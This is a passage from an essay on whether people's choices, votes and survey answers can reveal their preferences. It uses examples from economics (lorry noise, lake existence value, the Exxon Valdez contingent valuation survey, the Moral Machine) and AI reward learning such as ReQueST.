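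In a game, a researcher can look for variation in how moves change the situation, or in how the other players behave. Liu and Lin show that neither can replace the other. If Adam and Eve's game has two situations and each player has two moves, Adam has eight unknown payoffs. To determine them up to a constant, a researcher needs at least two different laws for how moves change the situation and three different policies for Eve.

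A payoff that depends on Eve's move but not on Adam's doesn't affect his immediate decision. It can still affect what he does if his move changes the situation Eve responds to next, so his choices may show whether he minds her playing Hawk. If Eve ignores everything he can influence, his choices will never show this, however often she changes her policy.

Even when the evidence exists, it may be very weak. Liu and Lin describe a rival who makes a certain move with probability 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502 in different settings. These differences meet the formal condition but provide almost no information. In the simplest case, policies that are ten times closer together require about a hundred times as much data. Liu and Lin also examined 2,204 quarterly records of US airline routes to see what could be learned from them about how Southwest's presence affects American's payoffs. Southwest was active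 in 95.4 per cent of the records. The most precise estimate of a contrast that depended on Southwest had an interval almost six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers and poachers. They show that a leader who never varies its policy may be unable to find a good one, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm picks the policies that should draw the most informative responses. Its shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations, close to the best possible rate.

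Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm can't learn how good or bad a patrol is for the poachers overall, just as Adam's move in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can't show how much he minds Eve playing Hawk. This doesn't matter to rangers, who only need to predict what poachers will do. But a city choosing where to send lorries needs to know how good or bad each option is for its residents overall.

### Giving the person the controls

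The direct solution is to let the woman decide. Suppose the city gives her a button. If she presses it tonight, no lorries come tomorrow, and if she doesn't, they come with probability one half. Her use of the button isn't enough to show how she feels about the lorries, because she may enjoy pressing it or resent getting out of bed. So the city also disconnects the button for a few months and tells her so. These two environments are value-distinguishing, because her choices depend only on what pressing is worth to her in itself when the button is disconnected, and also on the value of keeping the lorries away when it is connected.

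Suppose that getting up costs her 1, and that a noisy night is either 5 worse or 5 better for her than a quiet one. With a scale of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, she would press the button this often:

| | Dead button | Live button |
|---|---|---|
| She minds the lorries | 27% of nights | 78% of nights |
| She likes the lorries | 27% of nights | 4% of nights |

This assumes that she believes the live button works. If she thinks it has only a one in ten chance of working, a city that doesn't account for her doubt will infer that a quiet night is worth 0.5 to her instead of 5. Practice can correct this, because she will notice the street going quiet. But nobody can practice a decision they make only once, such as whether to flood a valley for a reservoir.

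She also has to understand where the lorries will go. If she thinks they will pass a hospital instead, she may leave the button alone for the patients' sake. Having the button may also make the noise annoy her more, because she could have stopped it.

The lorries also affect everyone else on the route. If 10,000 residents voted each night and the city followed one vote drawn at random, each vote would reveal even less than a signature on the petition against the lorries. If they took turns with the button, each would have control for one night every 27 years.

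A simulation would spare the neighbours and could give the woman any power at all, as Amin and Singh's unrestricted experimenter could. But if she knows it is a simulation, she knows the lorries in it won't pass her real house, and she may choose as she would in a computer game. Keeping her from knowing would mean deceiving her. The maze and poaching experiments can't show how much this matters, because their choosers were computer programs whose choices didn't depend on whether the environment was real.

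In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah asks whether an AI could learn a person's values even in principle. He assumes that researchers can put someone in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do. The woman could then remember having run the city's traffic for years, and would have no reason to doubt the controls. But she would still be choosing the noise herself, and she may feel differently about noise that somebody else sends.

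In the comments below the essay, a reader objected that someone with different life experiences would be a different person with different values. If the woman remembered years of directing lorries, even imaginary years, she might hear lorries as a haulier does. Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories and adding false ones only from the present onwards, so the woman would remember her own noisy nights followed by an imaginary month in charge of the traffic. This preserves more of who she is, though the imaginary month might change her too.

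Shah also thought that if different experiences make a different person with different values, then no AI that maximises a utility function would work, not just this method. A more hopeful commenter suggested that the AI could first learn how people want to live while they work out what they value, and then learn their values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this relies on people being right about how they want to live. For example, they might ask for freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about.

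## Can people's other choices reveal these preferences indirectly?

Even without a button, the woman can fit thicker windows, move to a quieter street, give money to a campaign, or vote for a mayor who promises to reroute the lorries. A researcher can observe these choices without rebuilding her environment or deceiving her. Some of them show how she feels about the lorries themselves, provided the researcher is right about why she makes them. Other choices, such as taking out insurance, give almost no evidence of how bad an event would be, even though they appear to.

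### Thicker windows and a quieter street

Suppose she would pay up to £8 a night for soundproof windows when the lorries are running, and up to £1 a night, for the warmth, when they aren't. Let $f(w,x)$ be what a night is worth to her in pounds, with traffic $w$ and windows $x$. With her ordinary windows, the harm the lorries do her is

$$f(\text{quiet},\text{ordinary}) - f(\text{noisy},\text{ordinary})$$
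$$= 8 - 1 + \big[f(\text{quiet},\text{soundproof}) - f(\text{noisy},\text{soundproof})\big]$$

The 8 and the 1 come from choices she could face. The bracket is how much she minds lorries she can't hear. Her choices about windows can't reveal it, because adding $k(w)$ changes the bracket but not the other two numbers. If the bracket is zero, the lorries cost her £7 a night and the researcher has recovered all of $k(w)$. If she still lies awake worrying about cyclists after the windows are fitted, £7 is too low.

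Economists call this kind of assumption weak substitution. Under it, once someone has enough of a private good, such as soundproofing, further improvements in the corresponding public good are worth nothing to them. *Can Weak Substitution be Rehabilitated?* traces the idea to Feenberg and Mills in 1980.

Moving house is better evidence because it lets her choose how much traffic passes her home. If she takes an otherwise identical flat on a quiet street for £200 a month more, then getting away from the lorries and their fumes is worth at least £200 a month to her. If she stays, it is worth at most £200 a month plus whatever she would lose by moving, which could be a great deal if her friends live nearby. Either way, the researcher learns only how much she minds lorries where she lives. The lorries still run past somebody's house after she leaves, and her move doesn't show whether she minds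 that. She also can't move away from something that would affect her wherever she lived, such as a change in the world's climate.

### How a family values its size

Governments that set benefits want to know how much more income a couple with two children needs to be as well off as a couple with none. Economists call the ratio of the two incomes an equivalence scale, and used to estimate it from what families buy. In 1979 Robert Pollak and Terence Wales objected that purchases show only conditional preferences, meaning how a family ranks bundles of goods given its size. The scale depends on unconditional preferences, which rank combinations of goods and family sizes. A couple who longed for children may need less extra money than a couple who didn't want them, even if both couples buy the same things.

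Suppose a couple with $n$ children has the utility function

$$a_n \log(\text{food}) + (1-a_n)\log(\text{other goods}) + k(n)$$

where $a_n$ is 0.2 without children and 0.4 with two. They spend 20 per cent of their budget on food in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, whatever $k(n)$ is. The term $k(n)$ is hidden for the same reason as $k(w)$, because nothing in the shopping basket changes it.

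The couple's shopping does show how the scale changes with prices. If food prices rise by 10 per cent, the couple needs 1.9 per cent more income without children and 3.9 per cent more with two, so the scale rises by about 1.9 per cent. It might rise from 1.4 to 1.43, or from 0.9 to 0.92 if they would give up a tenth of their income to have the children. In 1991 Richard Blundell and Arthur Lewbel proved the general result that revealed preference can identify changes in these scales but not their levels.

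Unlike the lorries, family size is often partly a choice. A couple who plan a third child show that they prefer having it to keeping the money and sleep they would lose, at least as they imagine the alternatives beforehand. Childlessness is weaker evidence of a couple's preferences, since some childless couples wanted children and couldn't have any. Their spending on fertility treatment is better evidence than their family size, because treatment gives them some influence over whether they have children.

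### The lake and its visitors

Economists often have to value things that nobody can buy, such as clean water in a public lake. In the 1970s, Karl-Göran Mäler showed how to do this using demand for a related private good, such as fishing trips, under a condition called weak complementarity. Brown (2008), in *Preference-Theoretic Weak Complementarity*, splits the condition in two. The first part, nonessentiality, means that enough of other goods can fully compensate people for giving up trips. Researchers can check this by seeing whether people stop going when trips become expensive enough. The second part, no existence value, means that someone who takes no trips doesn't care whether the lake is clean.

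Suppose an angler has £200 to spend in a season, and each pound she spends on other things is worth a pound to her. A trip costs her £4, and she would take one fewer trip for each £1 increase in the price.

| | Dirty lake | Clean lake |
|---|---|---|
| Trips at £4 each | 6 | 10 |
| Price at which she stops going | £10 | £14 |
| Value of the trips above what they cost | £18 | £50 |

The last row is the area under her demand curve and above the £4 price, which is half of 6 times £6 for the dirty lake and half of 10 times £10 for the clean one. Following Brown's procedure, a researcher first finds the bundle without trips that is as good as what she has now. With the dirty lake, her £200 and her fishing are as good as £218 and no trips. If there is no existence value, £218 and no trips would be equally good with a clean lake. But fishing in the clean lake is worth £50 to her, so she would need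 only £168 to be that well off. She would therefore give up £32 a season to have the lake cleaned.

Now suppose that a clean lake would also please her by £50 a season if she never went near it. She would still take 6 trips to the dirty lake and 10 to the clean one, but cleaning it would be worth £82 to her. The extra £50 is a $k(w)$, with the state of the lake as $w$. In 1967 John Krutilla argued that many people value wild places they will never visit, and economists now call this existence value. Weak complementarity recovers what the lake is worth to her as a place to fish, and it sets the rest to zero by assumption. (Economists who want to measure the rest usually turn to surveys.)

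Suppose the umbrella-carrier from the first example could also stay at home with the curtains drawn, which is worth 5 to them in any weather. Going out is worth 1 more than staying in when it rains and 5 more when the sun shines, so sun is better than rain by 4, as in the first table. The gardener goes out exactly as often, but staying in on a wet day is worth 10 to her because the garden is getting its water. A researcher who assumed that weather doesn't matter indoors would conclude that she prefers sun, when she prefers rain by 1.

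Sometimes the assumption is easy to accept. In *Implications of a Weaker Form of Complementarity*, Jon Neill (2015) gives the example of a public television station, which may be worth nothing to someone without a television set. The assumption is less convincing in a second example, water quality in Lake Michigan for people who don't swim, fish or sail there. Neill shows that when a good has existence value, a weaker assumption can still put an upper limit on what someone would pay for a small improvement.

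Brown shows that data can refute the assumption of no existence value if there are at least three goods on the market. Several economists had called this assumption untestable. If people who never visit the lake buy more bottled water and less bread when it is dirty, with the same incomes and prices, then the state of the lake must matter to them. But the test can't detect existence value in a non-visitor who is glad the lake is clean but buys the same things either way.

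### What a bet shows

People's bets on an event can depend on how much they would value money under each outcome, as well as on how likely they think each outcome is. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance, but money would be worth only half as much to him if she died. He will bet exactly like someone who thinks her chance of survival is two in three and who would value money equally either way.

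In general, if $p(w)$ is the probability someone gives to an event and $u(m)$ is the value of winning $m$ pounds, then

$$p(w)\,u(m) = q(w)\cdot\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\,u(m)$$

for any other probability $q(w)$ above zero. A researcher can attribute the other probability to the person, adjust the value of money to match, and predict all the same bets. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value of money may depend on which state of the world occurs.

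Baccelli is concerned with beliefs, but bets are even less useful for finding out how bad the event is. Mr Smith presumably thinks his wife's death would be a catastrophe, but as with the lorries, adding any $k$ to his utility for that outcome doesn't change what he chooses. Insurance has the same limitation. Parents who don't insure a child's life still care whether the child dies, but the payment would do little to help them. People insure against losses that money can make good, so their insurance choices show how useful extra money would be after the event and don't reveal $k(w)$.

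Drèze and Rustichini describe two ways round the problem of beliefs. The first uses hypothetical preferences, and was developed by Edi Karni and others, starting with Karni and Schmeidler (1980), *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, explains that a later version recovers people's probabilities if the researcher also knows how they would choose supposing the events had certain stated probabilities. Mr Smith, for instance, would have to say how he would bet if his wife's chances were exactly one in four. The second way needs no such answers, but it works only for people who can influence the event.

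### Drèze's remedy

Jacques Drèze proposed this second way in 1961. Suppose the woman is on the committee that plans the lorry routes, and can effortlessly make the chance of lorries on her street either one in four or three in four. A researcher can't see what she does, but offers her a payment if the lorries come and finds out what guaranteed sum she would consider equally good. Assume that a noisy night is £5 worse for her than a quiet one, and that a pound is worth the same to her on either night.

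If the payment is £4, she still does what she can to keep the lorries away, so she has a one in four chance of the money and values the offer at £1. If the payment is £9, she would rather have the lorries and the money, and she values the offer at £4.25. Each extra pound in the payment adds 25p to her price until the payment reaches £5, and 75p after that. The rate changes at £5 because that payment just makes up for the noise, so it reveals how much she minds. If a noisy night were instead worth £5 to her, the rate would change when the researcher charged her £5 for each one. If she had no influence over the lorries, her price would rise at a single rate, and nobody could tell from it whether she liked or hated them.

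Drèze's remedy therefore recovers the whole of $k(w)$ for events the person can influence enough. With more than two possible events, she must be able to produce at least as many independent patterns of probability as there are events. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that having some influence over every event isn't sufficient. Suppose the lorries might go past her house, past the school or nowhere, and she can change all three probabilities, but only in ways that keep the first two equal. If we add 5 to her utility when they pass her house and subtract 5 when they pass the school, her choices stay the same.

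The remedy doesn't help with events she can't influence. Drèze and Rustichini, quoted by Baccelli, wrote that for events "like the weather or macroeconomic realisations, this approach is of no use".

Baccelli also proves that someone with influence can bet just like an optimist who has none. Suppose the woman is not on the committee, thinks the chance of lorries is somewhere between one in four and three in four, and judges each offer by whichever chance in that range makes it most attractive. She would name the same prices, with the same change of rate at £5. So people who don't rank options by expected utility can reveal more about what they want than people who do. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, also from 2019, Baccelli uses a similar argument to show that researchers can sometimes identify a person's beliefs even when that person has no influence.

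This affects even the choice about the umbrella. Suppose the forecaster says only that the chance of rain is between 25 and 60 per cent, and the person judges each option by its worst expected utility in that range. Under the first of the original tables, the worst case is 6.4 for taking the umbrella and 5.2 for leaving it. Under the second, the gardener's, it is 8 for taking it and 8.2 for leaving it. So the first person takes the umbrella and the gardener leaves it, though neither can control the weather.

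To use this evidence, an observer has to know which chances the person considers possible and that she assumes the worst. Someone who maximised expected utility and put the chance of rain at 40 per cent would leave the umbrella behind whichever table described her preferences, so leaving it wouldn't show that she was a gardener. Baccelli warns that probabilities inferred from people who break the expected utility rule tend to mix what they believe with how they feel about uncertainty. The method also relies on people breaking that rule, which many decision theorists consider irrational.

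### Donations, votes and delegates

Most people have a little influence over many public decisions. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which an act changes the chance of an event, $D$ the utility difference between the event happening and not happening, and $e$ everything else that comes with the act, including its cost and any pleasure in doing it. The act is then worth

$$\delta D + e$$

to the person. Here $D$ compares the whole world with lorries to the whole world without them, so unlike the price of windows it includes the woman's concern for cyclists and for other people's sleep. If the researcher knows $\delta$ and $e$, acts of this kind can in principle recover all of $k(w)$.

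As with the petition against the lorries, $\delta$ is usually tiny. Suppose the woman gives £20 to a campaign for a ban on lorries, which raises the chance of a ban by 1 in 100,000. If the ban were her only reason for giving, it would have to be worth at least £2 million to her. She probably gave because she likes supporting her neighbours, which belongs in $e$. Or she may believe that her £20 raises the chance by 1 in 100, in which case the ban would only have to be worth £2,000 to her. The researcher sees the same donation in each case. A neighbour who gives nothing may care just as much but expect others to pay.

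In principle, a researcher could use bets to measure mistaken beliefs. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine someone who has just seen six heads in a row and bets on tails at worse odds than they could get on heads. If money is worth the same to them however the coin falls, they must believe that tails is more likely. The researcher can then interpret their other choices correctly. For example, if they arrange to get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, they prefer blueberries. But a pound may not be worth the same to the woman when she is short of sleep, so her bets on the ban have the same problem as Mr Smith's. And no bet she would take seriously could show whether she thinks her donation changes the chance of the ban by 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 50,000.

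A vote avoids part of the difficulty. The woman may go to the polling station out of duty, but once she is there, ticking either box takes the same effort. If the only question is whether to ban the lorries, her vote is some evidence of whether $D$ is positive or negative. It is little evidence of the size of $D$ unless the ballot includes a price. A vote for a ban that costs each household £60 a year suggests that the ban is worth at least £60 a year to her, and votes on several prices would narrow the range. With three options on the ballot, she may vote for her second choice because her favourite can't win.

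Even a sincere vote may not reflect what she wants for her own nights. One vote is unlikely to change the result, so many voters are presumably expressing a view about what is fair, or standing with their friends. People can also vote for one outcome while preferring that another happen without their choosing it, as with the brother's apology. In an extreme example from Köszegi and Rabin, someone always chooses cake over a painful death but would most like to have the death imposed on them. Nobody believes that people have this preference, but the person's choices can't rule it out.

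Delegation can reveal preferences about more outcomes, because the delegate can do things the person can't. If the woman votes for a mayor who promises to reroute the lorries, she is choosing between mayors who would run the whole city differently, and the lorries may be a small part of that difference. To isolate her preference about the lorries, a researcher would need many elections in which the candidates' promises varied independently. She may also choose a mayor because she trusts his judgement on matters she hasn't thought about. Her vote then shows confidence in him, but the researcher still has to find out what he would do and whether she would like it. At best, delegation reveals her preferences about the things she expected the delegate to change.

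### Requests, refusals and rules for AI

An AI that acts on requests gives people more choices. If a city's traffic system will keep lorries off a street when a resident asks, she can choose that outcome by asking, and her request is evidence of everything she dislikes about the lorries. But if the system never tells residents that it can reroute lorries, a lack of requests doesn't show whether the noise bothers them. When she does ask, her request shows only that she prefers a quiet night, with the trouble of asking, to what she thought would happen otherwise.

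In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusals can be clearer evidence of preferences than offers, because a generous offer may come from kindness or from fear of a refusal, whereas the person replying knows exactly what each answer will bring. In *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, Castillo, Cross and Freer describe an experiment in which 83 people played both roles in a series of these games. About half turned down at least one offer per game on average, which shows that they cared about something besides their own payment.

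An AI can learn as much from a refusal as from an acceptance if the person knows what will happen when they refuse. Suppose a traffic system proposes to send lorries past a woman's house on Tuesday night, and she knows that if she says no they will stay on the ring road. Her answer shows which route she prefers. If saying no only moves the lorries to Thursday, her answer shows which night she would rather have them pass.

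Switching to another product reveals preferences in the same way as giving up trips to the lake. Someone who leaves one AI delivery service for another shows how they value what each does for its customers, such as delivering parcels on time. But if the first company's vans keep residents awake, the vans will still come after one customer cancels. The company could infer from cancellations how people feel about the vans only by assuming that the vans don't bother non-customers. Residents can't opt out of the city's traffic system, so it doesn't allow even this comparison.

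Support for a rule, such as a ban on routing lorries through residential streets at night, can be evidence of preferences that switching can't reveal, because the rule concerns everybody's streets. But this evidence has all the weaknesses of a vote, and people also support rules for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, someone may back a law against AI systems changing the weather because they don't want a machine to decide, whatever weather they prefer. A system would be wrong to treat their support as evidence that they are content with the present weather.

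People will also adapt to being observed. If residents know that the traffic system protects the streets where people seem most bothered by noise, someone who barely minds it has a reason to ask for quiet as often as someone who hates it. Charging for each quiet night would discourage exaggeration, but it would also make richer residents seem to mind the lorries more.

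## Can people be asked about choices they will never face?

A researcher who wants to know whether the woman minds the lorries can ask her. A truthful answer would settle the question, even if years of watching her drive, clean and sleep had not. But she will never have to live with her answer, so she has little reason to think hard about it, and the researcher can't check it against anything she does. Economists have argued for decades about how far to trust such answers, mostly when using them to put a price on damage to nature. AI developers now train their systems on similar answers.

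### One question about the weather

Suppose we ask the person with the umbrella whether they would rather have a wet day with the umbrella tomorrow or a dry day without it. In the first of the original tables, the wet day is worth 6 and the dry day 10, so they would say dry. In the gardener's table, the wet day is worth 11, so she would say wet. If $k$ is the number added to both rain entries, the person will answer "wet" exactly when $6+k > 10$. One answer therefore shows whether $k$ is above or below 4, which an AI needs to know to choose between rain and sun.

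In the person's morning choices, $k$ is added to both options and cancels. In the question it is added to only one.

The researcher can find the size of $k$ by describing the gambles that Savage's theory needed but nobody could offer. Let $D$ be how much better a dry day without the umbrella is than a wet day without it. $D$ is 8 in the first table and 3 in the second. Behaviour has already shown that the umbrella is worth 4 in rain. The researcher asks the person to compare certain rain with the umbrella to a gamble without the umbrella that gives a chance $p$ of sun and otherwise rain. Measured from a wet day without the umbrella, the first option is worth 4 and the second is worth $pD$. The person with the first table is indifferent when $p$ is one half, so $D$ is 8.

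The gardener would take the certain rain even if $p$ were 1, which shows only that her $D$ is below 4. The researcher can then offer her a different choice, between certain sun without the umbrella and certain rain with a chance $q$ of having the umbrella. She is indifferent when $4q = D$, so if she gives $q$ as 3/4, $D$ is 3.

When a person's answers are inconsistent, how often they give each one also indicates the size of the utility difference. If the softmax rule with a scale of 1 describes the answers to the first question, the gardener says "wet" 73 per cent of the time and the other person 2 per cent. The logarithm of the odds is the utility difference, 1 for the gardener and −4 for the other person. This assumes that people are as erratic when they answer as when they act. If their answers are more erratic, this method will underestimate how much the weather matters to them relative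 to the umbrella.

Each comparison supplies one missing number, so a traffic system that can send no lorries, ten or a hundred past a house needs at least two comparisons. The wording of the question also matters. Asking the woman "Which would you rather wake up to?" instead of "Which would you choose?" avoids giving her an imaginary power and the responsibility that goes with it. A question of that kind can also cover the brother's unprompted apology, which she couldn't bring about by any choice.

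### The price of an oil spill

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Economists can estimate what fishermen and hotels lost from market records. But many Americans who would never visit the Sound also cared about the damage, and Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" that could show how much they cared. The value these people placed on the Sound is existence value, which weak complementarity sets to zero.

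Contingent valuation tries to measure how much people value something that no market sells by asking what they would pay for it. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe a survey they carried out for the State of Alaska. They spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the United States and questioned 1,043 people, a response rate of 75.2 per cent.

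Interviewers spent almost half of each 40-minute interview on explanation. They showed maps and photographs, but no pictures of oiled birds. They said that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 of the area's 1.5 million seabirds and sea ducks, that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected numbers to recover within five years. They then described a plan that would prevent a second spill like the first by having two Coast Guard ships escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years. Each household would pay a one-time extra federal tax, and interviewers quoted each household one of four amounts, chosen at random. They read out some reasons for voting against the plan, such as having more important things to spend the money on, and then asked how the person would vote.

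| Tax | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

A second question raised the amount for people who had voted for the plan and lowered it for everyone else. The two answers placed the most each person would pay within a range, such as $30 to $60. The median was about $30. The mean is less certain because it depends heavily on the few people who would pay a lot. It is at least $54 if we assume nothing about how the limits are distributed, and $97 if they follow a standard curve. Carson and colleagues multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, which they presented as a lower bound. An estimate that counted only lost recreation in the Sound was about $4 million.

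Researchers can also ask survey respondents what they believed when they answered, which a record of their donations can't show. About 7 per cent of respondents thought the escort ships would do nothing to reduce the damage. About 18 per cent volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and these people tended to vote against the plan whatever they thought of the Sound. Carson and colleagues estimate that the median would have been $42 if everyone had believed the plan would work completely.

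### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon sponsored a conference at which economists attacked the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for assessing damage from oil spills, then asked six social scientists whether it could rely on such surveys. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired the panel.

Arrow and colleagues were most struck by a survey result about birds dying in oil-filled ponds. On average, people said they would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. The questionnaire described 2,000 as much less than 1 per cent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 per cent, so the numbers may have seemed equally small. Someone who cares only whether a species survives could also reasonably give the same answer each time. But the payment for the first 2,000 birds was substantial, and the panel found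 it hard to see how a consistent person could then pay nothing for the other 198,000. Critics thought people were putting a price on the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which doesn't grow with the number of birds.

Answers like these could mislead a traffic system badly. Suppose the woman says she would pay £5 a night to be rid of ten lorries and the same to be rid of a hundred. A system that took both answers literally would calculate that once ten lorries have passed, another ninety do no harm, so it would send all the city's lorries down a few streets. Her answers might correctly show that she dislikes lorries but still be a poor guide to how to divide them among streets.

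The panel recommended strict conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and ask respondents to vote yes or no at a stated price. They should remind respondents of other things they could buy and of places that remain unspoiled, and then ask why they voted as they did. When in doubt, researchers should choose the method that gives the lower figure, and they must show that the answers vary with the size of the damage. The panel concluded that surveys meeting these conditions could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment".

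It also suggested asking whether people would pay more to prevent a new spill than a standard one, because market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. That is mildly encouraging for an AI that controls the weather, since it only has to find out whether someone prefers rain to sun.

Carson and colleagues had already followed most of these recommendations. They described the same spill to everyone, so they couldn't directly test whether people would pay more to prevent a larger one. But respondents who expected a second spill to do more damage than the first would pay more than average, and those who expected less damage would pay less. When another organisation repeated the survey two years later, it got almost identical results.

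This did not satisfy critics such as the economist Jerry Hausman (2012), who reviewed two decades of further research in *Contingent Valuation* and called the method "hopeless". He thinks its hardest problem to solve is probably insensitivity to scale, and believes that many respondents have no stable preferences to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly". Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) replied in *From Hopeless to Curious?* that he had reviewed the evidence selectively and that the debate was still open.

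If Hausman is right, asking the woman how much a quiet night is worth to her may create a preference where there was none. Her first night with a real button could do the same, but she could change her mind after a week of quiet streets. An interview gives her no such experience to learn from.

### Do people pay what they say?

The obvious test is to ask some people whether they would pay for something and ask others to actually pay. Economists call the difference between stated and actual payments hypothetical bias. Arrow and colleagues describe an experiment about keeping water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. More people said they would contribute than actually contributed when asked for cash on the spot, but those who gave money gave about as much as the others had said they would.

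*A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had each used the same method to measure hypothetical and actual payments. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, lower than the factor of two or three that economists commonly believed, although a few ratios were far higher. A later analysis of 462 comparisons from 87 studies found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about two. Xhakollari and Asioli (2025) still call the problem critical for choice experiments, in which people choose between several described options.

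The size of the bias matters when a system combines answers with other evidence. Suppose the woman says a quiet night is worth £7 to her, and rerouting the lorries would cost the city £5. If she has overstated the value by a factor of 1.35, a quiet night is worth £5.19 to her and the city should reroute the lorries. If she has overstated it by a factor of two, it is worth £3.50 and the lorries should keep their current route.

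All these tests use things that people can really buy or give money to, because the answers have to be compared with actual payments. No experiment can check a preference that none of the person's choices could show. The correction for the woman's answer about the lorries would have to come from studies of things like strawberries and charitable gifts, and nobody knows whether the same correction would apply. Arrow and colleagues proposed a closer test, surveying people about a tax for a public project and comparing the result with a real referendum. Even that would check the answers only against votes, which are imperfect evidence themselves.

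### When it pays to tell the truth

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued that economists shouldn't treat every hypothetical question alike, because some give people a reason to answer truthfully and others give them a reason not to. Suppose the government will take account of a survey and can make everyone pay if the plan goes ahead. Let $D$ be what the plan is worth to the woman in pounds, $t$ the tax, and $\delta$ the amount by which her "yes" raises the chance of the plan. Saying yes is then worth

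$$\delta(D-t)$$

to her. However small $\delta$ is, this is positive if the plan is worth more to her than the tax and negative if it is worth less, so she can't do better than tell the truth. If $\delta$ is zero, she loses nothing by any answer, including a careless one.

If she is asked instead whether she would donate to a campaign, she has a reason to say yes even if she never intends to pay, because a yes may encourage the campaign to start and she can decide later whether to give. This could explain part of the gap in the Montana experiment. Asking for the most she would pay also invites exaggeration, because she won't have to pay the amount she names. Carson and colleagues recognised a milder problem in their follow-up question. Someone who had voted for a $30 tax and then heard that the price might be $60 could suspect the government of planning to waste the difference, and so say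 no to a plan they thought was worth $60.

A simple yes-or-no vote therefore gives people the best incentives, but each vote reveals little. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) warn that this can make estimates imprecise and unreliable. A city would need many residents to vote at many prices, and it would learn more about the average resident than about the woman.

When an AI can change the weather and will act on people's answers, its questions about the weather are not purely hypothetical, because $\delta$ is above zero. Whether people have a reason to be truthful then depends on how the AI uses the answers. They have one if it proposes rain at a fixed charge and counts votes. If it gives more weight to people who say they feel strongly, they have a reason to exaggerate.

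### What should the machine do?

Millions of people have used the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, to judge outcomes that a machine would control. They saw pairs of accidents involving a driverless car whose brakes had failed, and chose which people or animals the car should spare. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest tendencies were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People cared much less about whether the car had to swerve.

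Because the website varied the details of each accident at random, the researchers could estimate how much each detail affected visitors' decisions. This is similar to estimating the weights in a reward function over outcomes that hardly any of the visitors will ever bring about.

But the visitors were volunteers, and they said what the car should do, which may differ from what they want for themselves. Someone may think a car should sacrifice its passenger to save five pedestrians, and still want to survive when she is the passenger. We also can't tell from the answers how much she would pay to be in a car that protected her, or how she would feel about a system that checked pedestrians' ages. Awad and colleagues also found systematic differences between countries, so the average answer may be a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

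### Showing people what hasn't happened

The designers of the Moral Machine chose its dilemmas. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had a learning system construct its own. Their method, ReQueST, first takes random actions in a training environment and builds a model of what tends to follow what. It then searches for imaginary sequences of events $\tau$ that make

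$$J(\tau) + c\log p(\tau)$$

as large as possible. Here $J$ measures how useful it would be to ask about the sequence, $p$ is how likely the model thinks it is, and the constant $c$ sets how realistic the questions have to be.

The method uses four versions of $J$. The first selects sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and the second selects sequences unlike any the user has already labelled. The third selects sequences with the highest predicted reward, so that the user can catch anything bad that the system has mistaken for good. The fourth selects sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which gives the system more examples of danger. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the system updates its reward models, and the cycle repeats. An agent acts on the result only after this process is finished.

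In one test, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started near the goal during training, with the trap in the opposite corner, and near the trap in the final test. Methods that used questions only about places the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST used questions about imaginary visits to the trap, learned to recognise every unsafe position, and produced an agent that never entered one. ReQueST also beat these methods at recognising handwritten digits of kinds missing from the training environment, and at a car-racing game. The navigation task needed unrealistic questions, with $c$ set to zero, while realistic questions worked best in the racing game.

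All the labels came from a program that knew the true rewards, so the experiments tested how well the method chose questions, not whether people could answer them. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used the method with paid human labellers in a simulated three-dimensional world. Their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

A learner like this could be used to ask people about the lorries, provided its model can represent them. ReQueST, unlike the learners that choose new environments for a demonstration, searches for outcomes whose estimated value is uncertain, whether or not anyone can bring them about.

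### What comparisons reveal

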